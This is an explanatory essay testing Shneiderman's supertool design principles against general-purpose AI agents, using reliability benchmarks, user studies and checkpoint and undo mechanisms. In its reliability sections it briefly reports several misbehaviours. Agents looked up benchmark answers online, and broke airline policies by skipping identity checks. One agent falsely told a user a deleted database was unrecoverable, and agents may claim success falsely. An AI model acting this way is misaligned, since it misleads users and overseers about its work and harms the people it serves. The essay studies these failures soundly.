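# Whether supertool design principles apply to general-purpose AI agents

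## What supertools and general-purpose agents are

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman uses the term "supertool" for a highly automated system that extends what people can do while leaving them in control of it and responsible for the results. He often gives the phone camera as an example. A general-purpose AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and chooses its own steps toward a goal stated in ordinary language. Companies have sold such agents for programming, office work, shopping and travel since 2024.

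Shneiderman, an emeritus professor at the University of Maryland, developed his design principles over four decades, starting from programs in which every keystroke had a visible effect. An agent may take a hundred actions in response to one instruction, often with nobody watching. People disagree about whether the principles apply to agents, because part of an agent's appeal is that it needs little attention.

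The argument depends on distinguishing three terms that people mix up in everyday speech. Automation is how much of the work a machine does. Autonomy is how far a system chooses and takes actions without a person deciding or approving them. Human control is a person's ability to set, foresee, stop, correct and undo what the system does. A washing machine is highly automated but has hardly any autonomy, since it only follows the program its owner picked.

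### Direct manipulation

Around 1980, most people operated computers by typing commands. Someone correcting a letter in a line editor saw one line at a time, typed an instruction to change it, and typed another to see the result. Shneiderman noticed that users of a few newer programs were delighted with them, and looked for what those programs had in common. He called this direct manipulation, in which users act on visible objects through quick, small, reversible steps and see the result at once. The term is usually dated to his 1982 journal article *The future of interactive systems and the emergence of direct manipulation*, which defined it, but he had already used it in a 1981 abstract, *Direct manipulation*.

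The fullest early account is Shneiderman's August 1983 article, *Direct Manipulation*. Its examples include full-screen text editors with an undo command and VisiCalc, an early spreadsheet in which changing one figure updated all the totals on the screen. His favorite example was driving, where turning the wheel left moves the car left and the changing view shows the driver how much more to turn. He compared the office software of the time to steering by typing a command to turn 30 degrees left, then typing another to find out where the car was.

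He expected users to see at once whether an action helps and change course if it doesn't, to worry less because they can undo their actions, and to predict the system's responses because they start every action themselves. He cited a finding that work in full-screen editors took half as long as in line editors, but much of his other evidence was users' enthusiasm. He also reported studies in which programmers with a detailed flowchart did no better than those who had only the code, and he acknowledged that the approach might not suit some complex applications.

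By 1997 he had an opponent in view. In *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*, a paper of that year, Shneiderman set his approach against "agents", programs that would work out what users wanted or act on a vague statement of their goals. One proposal he mentioned was a program that would search the web for a low price on a trip to Hawaii. He doubted that a computer could determine intentions so easily. Even occasional surprises do damage, he argued, because users have to stop and see what happened, and may be unable to predict the next change or restore the earlier state. He complained too that advocates of agents usually avoided the question of who is responsible for failures. His evidence that people shun unpredictable systems was thin: pilots who disengage automatic piloting devices, and owners of video recorders who doubted they could program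 them. (He made the same case that year in public debates with Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab, as Shneiderman later recalled in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*.)

An interface may also shape how people think of a computer. In *Direct manipulation*, part of a retrospective on the Xerox Star office computer, Johnson and Roberts observed that direct manipulation encourages users to think of a system as a tool, while a natural-language interface encourages them to think of it as an assistant or coworker. Today's agents take instructions in natural language.

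### The chart of automation against control

From the 2010s on, Shneiderman extended these ideas to machine learning under the name human-centered AI. The central paper, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020), starts from a ten-step scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. The scale runs from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. On such a scale, more automation always means less human control. Shneiderman thinks this picture has misled designers ever since, including those who wrote the standard levels for self-driving cars.

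He replaces the line with a chart that has automation on the horizontal axis and human control on the vertical one, so a design can be high on both. An airbag has high automation and low control because a crash leaves no time for anyone to decide. Piano playing has high control and low automation because people play for the sake of doing it. Clocks, mousetraps and land mines are low on both.

The elevator and the phone camera combine high automation with high human control. An elevator passenger presses a button to choose a floor, and software does the rest, from coordinating several cars to keeping the doors shut between floors. Firefighters can override the system. A phone camera sets its own aperture and focus and compensates for a shaking hand. The photographer frames the picture, chooses the moment, and can tap the screen to correct the focus if the camera has focused on a bush instead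 of the person behind it.

The chart also has two danger zones at its edges. Too much human control lets people make fatal mistakes that a simple lock would prevent, such as the one that keeps a self-cleaning oven shut above 600 degrees Fahrenheit. Shneiderman (2022), in *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems*, uses the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning about too much automation. The plane's flight-control software, MCAS, depended on a single sensor. Its designers believed MCAS could not fail, left it out of the user manual and did not train pilots to switch it off, and two crashes killed 346 people.

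One type of product can fall in any of the four quarters, depending on its design. The 2020 paper uses hospital pain relief as an example. A plain morphine drip is low on both axes. A machine that sets doses from body sensors is more automated, but it gives the patient no control and can't measure how much pain the patient feels. A trigger that the patient squeezes gives them control, and a lockout of six to ten minutes between doses helps prevent overdosing. Shneiderman's preferred design keeps the trigger, adds sensors and machine learning to choose the dose, explains its limits to the patient, and has a hospital control center monitor hundreds of devices.

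Shneiderman charts designs by their levels of automation and human control. He puts well-understood, predictable tasks, such as an automatic transmission's gear changes, at high automation with less control. He writes that complex, poorly understood tasks in varying contexts need designs with high levels of both. Errands and office projects fit that description well, so by his chart a general-purpose agent ought to give its user a great deal of control. But he expects a task to move toward computer control as its setting becomes standard, giving elevator shafts as an example.

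The chart has gaps that matter for agents. Its axes have no units, and Shneiderman lists objective measures of control and autonomy as work still to do. The chart also doesn't separate autonomy from automation, and he often writes "automation/autonomy" as if they were one thing. A dishwasher and an agent could be placed equally far to the right, although only the agent chooses what to do next.

### Six principles and four properties

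The same paper gives six rules, which Shneiderman calls the Prometheus Principles, for building systems in the high-high quarter. The table lists each one with an example from his writing and the system property it supports.

| Principle | Example | Property it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent interfaces, so that users can form, express and revise what they intend | A cook switches an oven from baking to broiling partway through | Predictability, direct control |
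| Continuous visual display of the objects and actions of interest | A phone shows the picture before the user takes it | Predictability, direct control |
| Rapid, incremental and reversible actions | A text editor's undo command restores the previous version | Reversible actions, direct control |
| Informative feedback that acknowledges each user action | An elevator button lights up | Informative feedback |
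| Progress indicators | A display shows which floor the elevator has reached | Informative feedback |
| Completion reports | A tone sounds and the doors open | Informative feedback |

The four properties in the last column overlap. For instance, an undo command also gives the user control, and a user who can see the current state can better predict the next one. The properties are still a more usable test than the six rules, because several of the rules assume a screen full of objects, which an agent may not have. They are also close to Shneiderman's own shorthand for a successful design: comprehensible, predictable and controllable.

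### What counts as a supertool

The word supertool belongs to the same campaign. On *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, a web page introducing his book *Human-Centered AI*, Shneiderman (2022) looks forward to a future "filled with supertools that amplify human abilities". His examples are modest. Slides for a talk by Shneiderman (2021) show camera controls, a choice of navigation routes, text autocompletion, spelling correction and the Bloomberg Terminal, a workstation for financial traders. The Next Web's *Why we need human-centered AI* (2022) adds sliders for choosing music and checkboxes for narrowing a product search. In nearly all of these examples, the software proposes or adjusts and a person chooses.

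The book pairs each design metaphor that Shneiderman likes with one he doesn't, and the supertool's rejected partner is the "intelligent agent". The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Book Review* (2022) describes the agent in that pair as software that thinks like a human, and the supertool as powerful automation that complements one. A program that rebooks flights need not imitate a human, so Shneiderman's rejection may not apply to it. Whether the program leaves its user in control is a separate question that depends on its design.

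The concept of a supertool is loosely defined. Hoque, Shin and Elmqvist, who are sympathetic to Shneiderman, write in *Harder, Better, Faster, Stronger* (2024) that despite the many examples there is still no "clear definition or generative mechanism" for such tools, so designers have no procedure for making one. Their working definition requires a tool to be interactive software, have a human user and contain an AI model, which may be as simple as linear regression. The tool should also amplify, augment, empower or enhance what people do, and its developers should attend to concerns such as fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy, though the researchers grant that not every tool will address all of them. The four properties are more useful here than this definition because both a spelling checker and an agent that empties its owner's inbox by mistake can meet its basic requirements.

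In *On Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Gloria Andrada objects to the idea of amplification itself. She points out that getting more done does not always extend a person's abilities. Sometimes people hand an ability over to the machine and lose it, and she mentions the effect of GPS on people's sense of direction. Her objection applies more strongly to an agent than to a camera. Still, she agrees with Shneiderman that interfaces that strengthen human control are crucial.

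### How an agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program carries out some of that text as instructions. Suppose an airline cancels a traveler's Thursday flight to Lisbon.

1. The traveler types a goal: get me to Lisbon by noon on Friday, and sort out the hotel. The surrounding program sends this to the model together with standing instructions and a list of the available tools.
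2. The model produces either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and supplies its inputs. Here the call is a search of the traveler's email for the booking.
3. The surrounding program executes the call. The model itself never touches the mailbox.
4. The program adds the result, a confirmation with a booking number, to the text that the model has received so far.
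5. The model runs again on this longer text and produces the next step, perhaps a call that opens the airline's website. The cycle repeats until the model writes a closing message instead of a tool call, the user stops it, or it reaches a limit on time or cost.

An action is any step in which an agent reads or changes something outside itself. Searching the mailbox and comparing flights only read information, while confirming a seat and writing to the hotel change something. The agent's closing message, called the completion report, states what it did and whether it succeeded.

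The surrounding program receives the model's output before anything is executed, so designers can make it block a call, record it, or hold it until the user approves. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, released in 2025, had a visual browser, a text browser, a command line and direct connections to other software, and the model picked among them. The agent asked permission before actions with consequences, according to The Decoder, and the user could interrupt it or take over the browser.

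### What "open-ended" adds

People left machines to work unattended long before language models existed. Shneiderman's examples include a dishwasher that runs for an hour on sensors and timers, and a thermostat that keeps a house warm all winter. He accounts for such cases by separating control into time frames, with the thermostat managing the temperature from minute to minute and the homeowner managing it over the day and the season. The length of time an agent runs unattended therefore does not distinguish it from these appliances.

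The difference lies in how the steps are chosen. A thermostat compares one number with another and turns the heating on or off, so its designers could know and test everything it would do before they sold it. An agent with a browser and a command line can do whatever websites and operating systems permit, and no designer has a full list of those actions. The goal doesn't determine the steps either. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) suggested that users ask the agent to "plan and buy ingredients to make Japanese breakfast for four". The request doesn't specify a menu, budget or shop, so the agent has to choose them. The Lisbon traveler left similar gaps, such as whether a flight that lands at 11:40 counts as being there by noon, and whether a stop in Madrid is acceptable if it saves the cost of the first night's hotel. A camera may focus on the wrong thing, but it doesn't have to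 interpret a request.

NASA's Mars rovers are the closest precedent for general-purpose agents among Shneiderman's examples. They find their own way around obstacles, while controllers on Earth choose the destinations and deal with equipment failures. So he accepts machine autonomy over short stretches within a plan that people control. But the rovers have a staffed control room, whereas someone using an agent may not be available to step in while it works.

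The wording of the principles also fits agents poorly. In the 2020 paper, informative feedback means acknowledging each *user* action. The Lisbon traveler takes one action, but the agent might take thirty, so the agent could meet the literal requirement by replying that it has started. To be useful, the principle must also cover the agent's actions, which is a harder requirement than any Shneiderman set for elevators.

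### Agents on sale since 2024

The main products, with what each lets the agent do:

- March 2024: Devin, from the startup Cognition, writes and tests software with its own command line, code editor and browser.
- October 2024: Anthropic's computer use feature lets its Claude models operate a desktop. The model receives screenshots and returns mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes.
- January 2025: OpenAI's Operator fills in forms and places orders on websites through a browser that OpenAI hosts.
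- February 2025: Anthropic's Claude Code works in a programmer's terminal, where it reads and edits files and runs commands.
- March 2025: Manus, from a startup of Chinese origin, does research and other computer work on a virtual machine in the cloud, and continues after the user has left.
- July 2025: ChatGPT agent combines Operator's use of websites with the analysis of an earlier research tool. Through connectors it also reaches apps such as Gmail.
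- November 2025: OpenClaw, an open-source agent first published under another name, runs on the user's own computer. It takes instructions through chat apps and can read files, run commands and control a browser.
- July 2026: ChatGPT Work carries out office projects across apps and files. A year earlier, the agent mode in OpenAI's browser had tended to stop after a few minutes; Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026) quotes the company's promise that the new product can stay with a project for hours.
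- July 2026: Presence, for businesses, answers questions, uses company systems and takes approved actions, by the account of OpenAI (2026), and it can escalate.
- September 2026: OpenAI's Dots are always-on agents, each with its own cloud computer and browser. They can connect to more than 4,000 apps and ask for approval before sensitive actions, as Keverenge reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (2026).
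- October 2026: Anthropic's Claude Duet, a research preview for paying subscribers in the United States, picks out which tasks deserve attention. Anthropic acknowledges that it can still pick wrongly, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Unveils Claude Duet To Challenge OpenAI And Meta* (2026).

The two newest products change the first step of the loop, where the Lisbon traveler typed a request. A Dot monitors ongoing work and can suggest or complete the next step while its user is away, and Duet judges what needs doing. Shneiderman's first principle gives users a place to form, express and revise their intent, but these agents begin some of the work before users have expressed any.

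## Whether users can predict what an agent will do

Shneiderman expected people to predict a program's responses because they start every action themselves. An agent's user starts only the first one. For an agent, "predictable" can mean at least four things. The traveler who asked an agent to get them to Lisbon by noon on Friday can illustrate each:

- Repeatability: the same request gives the same result. If the traveler could send the request five times from the same starting point, the agent would arrange a Friday morning arrival every time.
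- Robustness: small changes of wording or setting don't change the result. "I have to be in Lisbon by midday Friday" works as well as the original sentence, and so does the original sentence after the airline redesigns its website.
- Calibration: the agent's confidence matches its success. Of all the trips that it rates 80% likely to be right, about 80% are right.
- Foreseeability: the user can tell in advance what an instruction will bring about. The traveler knows, before sending the request, whether the agent will pay extra to avoid a stop in Madrid.

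Shneiderman means only foreseeability. Researchers can measure the other three without a user present, but foreseeability depends on what a particular person expects. An agent that books the stop in Madrid every time is repeatable, but it will still surprise a traveler who assumed a direct flight. Repeatability does help, because people learn what a tool does by trying it, and they can't learn much if the result keeps changing.

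### Twelve measures of reliability

Princeton University researchers have made the most detailed measurements, in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). They took their approach from the engineering of aircraft, nuclear reactors and cars, where an average success rate is not enough to certify a system. They defined twelve metrics in four groups and scored each metric from 0 to 1, with 1 the best. The "predictability" group measures how well calibrated the agent's own confidence is, not whether users can foresee what the agent will do.

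| Group | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed, averaged over tasks |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference (Jensen–Shannon divergence) between how often two runs use each type of action |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the average number of edits that turn one run's sequence of actions into another's, as a share of the longer sequence |
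| Consistency | Resources | e to the power −v, where v is the average variation in cost, time and similar quantities, relative to their means |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy, with a ceiling of 1 |
| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio when data fields and formats change |
| Robustness | Wording | The same ratio when the instruction has different words but the same meaning |
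| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | The share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent broke none of the set rules |
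| Safety | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of the worst violation in tasks that had one (low 0.25, medium 0.5, high 1) |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA tests general assistants, and the researchers used the 165 tasks in its validation set, which require web browsing, working with files and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where the agent talks with a customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. The researchers used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors such as wrong answer keys.

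Each agent attempted every task five times, with the model's randomness set to zero where the provider allowed it. To test robustness, the researchers had a language model write five paraphrases of each instruction, made tools fail 20% of the time, and changed names and formats in the data. They asked each agent to rate its confidence after it finished, and another language model judged whether it had broken any rules.

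The final version of the paper and Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an online dashboard, add GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Neither includes the GPT-6 and Gemini 4 generation. Both correct an error in the preprint, whose formula gave a task zero for outcome consistency unless all five runs agreed. The preprint's figures therefore understate how consistent agents were.

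### Accuracy has risen faster than reliability

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of model releases, but overall reliability rose only a little. Overall reliability is the average of the scores for consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues found that it improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. In the dashboard's table, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80% and reliability from 0.69 to 0.87.

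Part of this contrast comes from how accuracy and reliability are scored. An agent that fails a task every time is perfectly consistent by the formula, and the least accurate agent in the table has a higher outcome consistency than all but four of the others. A poor agent therefore already has a fairly high reliability score and less room to improve. As a share of the distance from the lowest score in the table to a perfect score, the highest accuracy is about 76% of the way and the highest reliability about 58%, so reliability still lags, but by less than in the raw figures.

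The best outcome consistency in the table is 0.87. A task that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36 and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04, so a score of 0.87 means that the agent's result varied on roughly 14% to 20% of tasks, which is a lot for software given the same request each time. The agents tended to use the same kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

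Rewording an instruction reduced most agents' accuracy more than broken tools or changed data formats did. The agents in the table kept between 76% and 96% of their normal accuracy when given a paraphrased instruction. This is a problem for a product that people operate by typing sentences. Users of direct manipulation never faced it, because a menu command has only one wording.

Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, with Claude models doing especially well. Discrimination, or how well confidence ratings help the user identify which results to distrust, has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. The most accurate agent in Princeton's table succeeds 80% of the time and has a discrimination score of 0.54, where random confidence ratings would score 0.5. Its average confidence may be about right, but its ratings give the user almost no help in choosing which results to check. The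 agent also gives these ratings after it finishes the work, so even a perfectly calibrated rating can help the traveler decide whether to check the booking, but not predict what the agent will book.

These results come from two benchmarks, each run with only one surrounding program, and other programs might change the scores. Rabanser and colleagues accept that consistency isn't always desirable, since someone who uses an agent for brainstorming wants different ideas each time. They argue that accuracy would guarantee reliability only at 100%, because two agents that fall short of it can fail in very different ways.

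### What an average success rate hides

Suppose two agents each attempt the same ten tasks many times, and both succeed on 90% of attempts. Agent A succeeds nine times out of ten on every task, while agent B always succeeds on nine of the tasks and always fails on the tenth. If each agent attempts a randomly chosen task five times, agent A has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of succeeding every time. Agent B has a 90% chance, because it succeeds every time unless the chosen task is the one it always fails.

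On the outcome-consistency metric, agent A scores 0.64 and agent B scores 1. Agent B is also much easier to work with. After a few attempts, its user knows which task to do by hand and can leave the rest to the agent. Agent A's user has to keep checking everything, because a task that succeeded one day may fail the next.

Real agents are mixtures of the two. METR, a research organization, tests agents mainly on programming, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, after finding out how long each task takes a skilled person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If we suppose that the agent succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, its average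 success rate is 50%, but after one success on a task it has an 83% chance of succeeding on that task again, so experience with a particular task makes the agent's results much easier to predict.

METR summarizes such results as a time horizon, the task length at which an agent's success rate is 50%. It estimates this length by fitting a curve to the agent's success rate as tasks get longer, and does the same for 80%. GPT-5's 50% time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Task length is measured by how long people take, so this figure does not mean that GPT-5 can work alone for two hours. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

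By 2026 the test was becoming too easy for the strongest models. In January, METR (2026) noted that even its enlarged set had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that lengths above 16 hours are unreliable. The results also depend increasingly on how the analysts fit the curve. A March post by METR (2026) describes a correction that cut the 50% lengths of recent models by up to 20%.

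Leaving an agent unsupervised would require a much higher success rate than either threshold, since the agent is still predicted to fail one task in five at the 80% length. METR gives no figure for 99% because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. It expects the 99% length to grow much like the other two, which have followed very similar trends.

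For the newest models, the best evidence on repeatability comes from simple questions instead of long tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The researchers sampled six answers to each question and used them to estimate how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of the four questions in a group four times.

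The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When all 16 answers had to be right, they averaged 85.8%, and the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Small differences between models grow under this stricter rule. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind under the stricter rule.

These models resemble agent B more than they might seem to. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors fell at random on 2.2% of answers, it would get a question right on all 16 tries only about 70% of the time. It actually does so 92.4% of the time, so its errors must be concentrated on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right, and half from answers that varied between tries.

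Users will have a harder time finding out which questions those are. In most of the groups where a leading model made mistakes, it made them on only one question and answered the three nearly identical questions correctly every time. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. A user who had tried one of the other three variants would have had no reason to expect that failure.

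Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that had made at least one model fail during development, so the failure rates are higher than in everyday use. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, less than the leading models scored on single tries, but people did not take the stricter test. The models had no tools, so the exam measures only one component of an agent.

### Errors over many steps

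A common calculation appears to rule out long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of completing a 70-step task without an error is 0.99^70, or about 50%. For a 200-step task, it is 13%.

The arithmetic is right, but it gives the chance that no step goes wrong, not the chance that the task succeeds. Programmers make errors all day and still finish programs, because they run the code, see it break and fix it. An agent in a loop can do this too, since it receives the result of each action before choosing the next. If it repairs nine out of ten of its errors, only 0.1% of steps leave an error in place, and the chance of success over 70 steps rises to 93%.

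Agents recover well from some errors. When Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail, 13 of the 15 agents kept at least 92% of their normal accuracy. But a tool that fails usually returns an error message. If the agent misreads "by noon" as the departure time, it gets no such message and can carry out every later step correctly while arranging the wrong trip. Some actions, such as sending an email, also can't be undone even if the agent notices the mistake.

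The calculation also assumes that errors are independent and that all steps are equally risky. Measuring success on whole tasks, as METR does, is better because the results account for any errors the agents repaired. Success still falls as tasks get longer, so repair doesn't cancel the accumulation of errors.

### What people expected of agents

None of these measurements involves a user's expectations. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, September 2025) observed people forming them. The 31 participants, all in the United States and new to agents, thought aloud while using Operator and Manus. They made 62 attempts in all, each trying two of three tasks: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on their own development.

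Many participants didn't know what would happen when they sent a request. People hesitated because a request might set off a long stretch of unwanted work, which the researchers call "prompt gambling". One participant thought you had to "make sure that your initial prompt is perfect". Others gave the agent only the first step of a job, planning to continue from there, but the agent treated that step as the whole job.

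One participant expected to supply material for the slides and was pleasantly surprised that the agent had done the research itself. Other surprises were unpleasant. A participant who asked for slides about bats got a series of pictures with hardly any text, which would have suited a speaker who already knew the subject. When Operator asked a participant to take over the browser and sign in to Google Slides, the participant thought it was handing the job back. Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, often without realizing it because Operator simply froze.

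Participants still liked the agents. Average scores on a standard usability questionnaire ranged from 69 out of 100, for slides in Operator, to 91, for slides in Manus. People evidently tolerate a lot of unpredictability when the result is impressive and the stakes are low. This counts against Shneiderman's belief that users shun systems that surprise them, though the novelty of agents may have raised the scores, and the researchers had chosen jobs they knew the agents could do. The researchers also didn't compare participants' predictions with what the agents did, so we don't know how often the predictions were wrong.

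The models behind such products have improved greatly since the study, so they should freeze or lose track of the task less often. It's less clear that they have become easier to predict. A user who just asks for slides about bats still hasn't said how much the speaker knows, and a more capable agent has more ways to fill in the missing detail.

Users' intuitions about difficulty are also a poor guide. Kelly and colleagues compared 19 categories of question and found that models tended to do better in the categories that people found harder, with a correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always get right. Models had trouble counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people find easy, and an agent that works from screenshots depends on skills like these. The comparison is rough, since people and models answered different sets of questions,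 but it suggests that a task being simple for a person is weak grounds for trusting an agent with it.

Agents change too quickly for practice to replace intuition, whereas a driver who learns how a car handles can rely on that knowledge for years. Kelly and colleagues finished writing their questions in late July 2026 and published less than four months later, and 16 of the 18 models they tested came out in between. Shome and colleagues cite earlier research in which an update made a model more accurate but also made its users' understanding of it out of date, so the users and the model performed worse together.

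### Predicting outcomes instead of steps

Defenders of delegation can reasonably reply to much of this that users need to predict only the outcome. A taxi passenger names a destination and expects to arrive, without knowing which turns the driver will take. One of Shome and colleagues' participants, who ignored the agent's running commentary, said "I just want the thing done". If users care only about the outcome, an agent that takes its actions in a different order each time has done nothing wrong.

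Shneiderman's own examples support this reply. An elevator passenger doesn't know which car will come or where it will stop on the way, and few photographers could say what aperture their phone will use. Both devices count as supertools because the person can foresee the result, so it would be unfair to require an agent's user to foresee every click.

The reply works best when the result is easy to check and a failed attempt has no lasting effects. A programmer can ask for a function, run the tests and throw the code away if they fail. Rabanser and colleagues think coding assistants became popular despite imperfect reliability because a person reviews the output before it takes effect. Trying again can also help if results vary. In Humanity's First Exam, allowing four tries instead of one raised the score of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of the weakest models, from 69% to 84%. It raised GPT-6.2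 Astra's score by only 0.1 points, because retrying doesn't help on questions a model always fails.

However, checking can be harder than it looks. A participant in the Johnny study noticed that Manus had invented courses for the $2,000 budget. Another wondered how a company could make money renting out a Fiat for $10 a day. A less attentive user would have accepted both plans. An agent may also falsely report that it succeeded. The Lisbon traveler can check the arrival time in seconds but may not discover until Friday night that the hotel never received the change of date.

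A taxi ride also has features that an agent's work lacks. "The airport" fully describes the outcome the passenger wants, while "sort out the hotel" leaves part of the outcome unspecified. The passenger can look out of the window and object to the route. The fare is also fairly predictable, whereas an agent's use of time and money typically varies by roughly 20% to 40% of its average when it repeats a task, judging by the resource scores in Princeton's table.

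The reply fails when the agent can do harm on the way to a good result. A passenger who arrives on time would still object if the driver had hit a cyclist. In the airline tasks, Rabanser and colleagues looked for agents that changed bookings without authorization, got a charge or refund wrong, skipped an identity check or let a customer talk them out of a policy. Wrong amounts were the most common violation. An agent that skips the identity check and refunds the right customer produces the outcome the airline wanted, but it would also refund an impostor.

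While auditing their tests on GAIA, the Princeton researchers found many cases in which an agent had gone straight to a website that hosted the benchmark's answers. Its answer would have matched the key, which is easy to check, but the score would not have measured what the agent could do. The researchers had to look at the agent's steps to discover this, and they blocked the sites in the final version.

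So for tasks with possible side effects, users need to foresee more than the outcome but less than every step. The traveler needs to know that the agent won't cancel the return flight or give a passport number to the wrong website, but not which pages it will open. Of the twelve metrics, compliance comes closest to measuring this kind of predictability. The four most accurate agents in the dashboard's table broke a rule in 1% to 6% of tasks. At those rates, a person who delegates one errand a week could see between about one violation every two years and three a year, and a company that handles a thousand refunds a day would see 10 to 60 a day.

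## Which agent actions can be undone

Users rely more on undo when they are less able to foresee what an agent will do. A text editor's undo command, Shneiderman's example of reversible action, is dependable because the editor holds the whole document and changes nothing else. An agent may change files, bookings and other people's inboxes within a few minutes, and each has its own rules about what can be undone.

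### Reversal, compensation and containment

People use the word "undo" for different remedies:

- Full reversal: everything returns to its earlier state at an acceptable cost.
- Compensating action: a later action offsets the effect without restoring the earlier state, as a refund or a correction does.
- Containment: a limit on what the agent can reach keeps its mistakes in a space that someone can restore or discard. Unlike the other two, it has to be in place before the mistake.

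File edits are the simplest actions to undo. If a copy of the old version exists, restoring it fully reverses the change to the file, but not any effects the change has already had elsewhere. For example, if an agent enters wrong prices in a file that an online shop reads, customers may order at those prices before someone restores the old file, and those orders will still need compensation.

Restoring a deleted database from a backup recovers only the data that existed when the backup was made. If the backup dates from 2 a.m. and the agent deletes the database at 3 p.m., the company loses 13 hours of orders and has to reconstruct them from payment records or ask customers to order again. Users also need to know that they can restore the database. In the Replit incident of 2025, the agent wrongly told its user that a deleted database could not be recovered.

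An agent can't take back a sent email, since the recipient may already have read it. A second message can correct a wrong date, but it can't undo the disclosure of a colleague's salary. Gmail's "undo send" waits up to 30 seconds before sending the message, so it is a small-scale form of containment rather than a reversal.

A mistaken refundable booking is easier to undo than a mistaken cancellation. If the traveler's agent books the wrong flight to Lisbon and cancels before the deadline, the traveler gets a refund, which almost fully reverses the mistake. If the agent cancels the right flight, the airline may sell the seat or raise the price before anyone tries to rebook it.

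Nobody can take back a leaked password, but its owner can change it so that the leaked one no longer works. Changing it within a minute may compensate for the leak nearly perfectly, but changing it a week later does nothing about whatever an intruder has already copied. A leaked passport number is worse because replacing a passport takes much longer.

Whether an agent's action can be undone depends heavily on the system it acts in. When a person deletes a file by hand, most computers move it to a recycle bin, whereas a script usually deletes it outright. Whether an action can be undone also depends on how soon someone notices the mistake, because refund deadlines pass and backup services discard old copies. A person using a text editor sees a mistake at once and presses undo, but an agent's user may find out hours later, after the agent has done other work that depends on it.

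### How checkpoints work in coding agents

Coding agents come closest to offering Shneiderman's undo command, because most of what they change is text files in one folder. Many of them save checkpoints, which are saved states of the files or the session to which the user can return. In Claude Code, the process has five steps:

1. The user sends a request, and Claude Code creates a new checkpoint.
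2. Before one of its file-editing tools changes a file, Claude Code saves a copy of that file.
3. If the user doesn't like the result, they open a menu of their earlier requests and pick one.
4. They choose whether to restore the files, the conversation or both.
5. Claude Code deletes any files it has created since that request and returns the ones it edited to their saved content.

It keeps file copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session. By default it deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one.

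Rewinding works in larger steps than the small increments Shneiderman had in mind. A single request can lead to a hundred edits with no checkpoint between them. A user who objects only to the ninetieth edit must either rewind and lose the other 99 or repair that edit some other way.

The biggest gap is in undoing shell commands, the typed instructions an agent uses to run programs and manage files. Each edit made with Claude Code's editing tool specifies which file will change, so Claude Code can copy the file first. A shell command can rewrite or delete thousands of files, and its wording may not show which ones, so Claude Code doesn't track these changes. It can restore a file changed by a shell command only if one of its editing tools had also changed that file in the main conversation.

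A rewind also does not undo most edits by subagents, which are helpers that the main agent starts for part of a job, and it now skips links to files stored elsewhere. According to Claude Code's *file checkpointing* guide, rewinds before version 2.1.216 wrote and deleted files through such links, so the undo command could damage files outside the project.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, also takes automatic snapshots of the agent's changes, but not of edits the user makes by hand. It takes one for every request that leads the agent to change code, according to a reply in the company's forum thread *Cursor 3*. Sessions with Cursor's cloud agents deliberately have no restore button, according to a reply in the thread *Restore Checkpoint not an option*. Those agents work on a remote copy of the project, which the user can reject as a whole.

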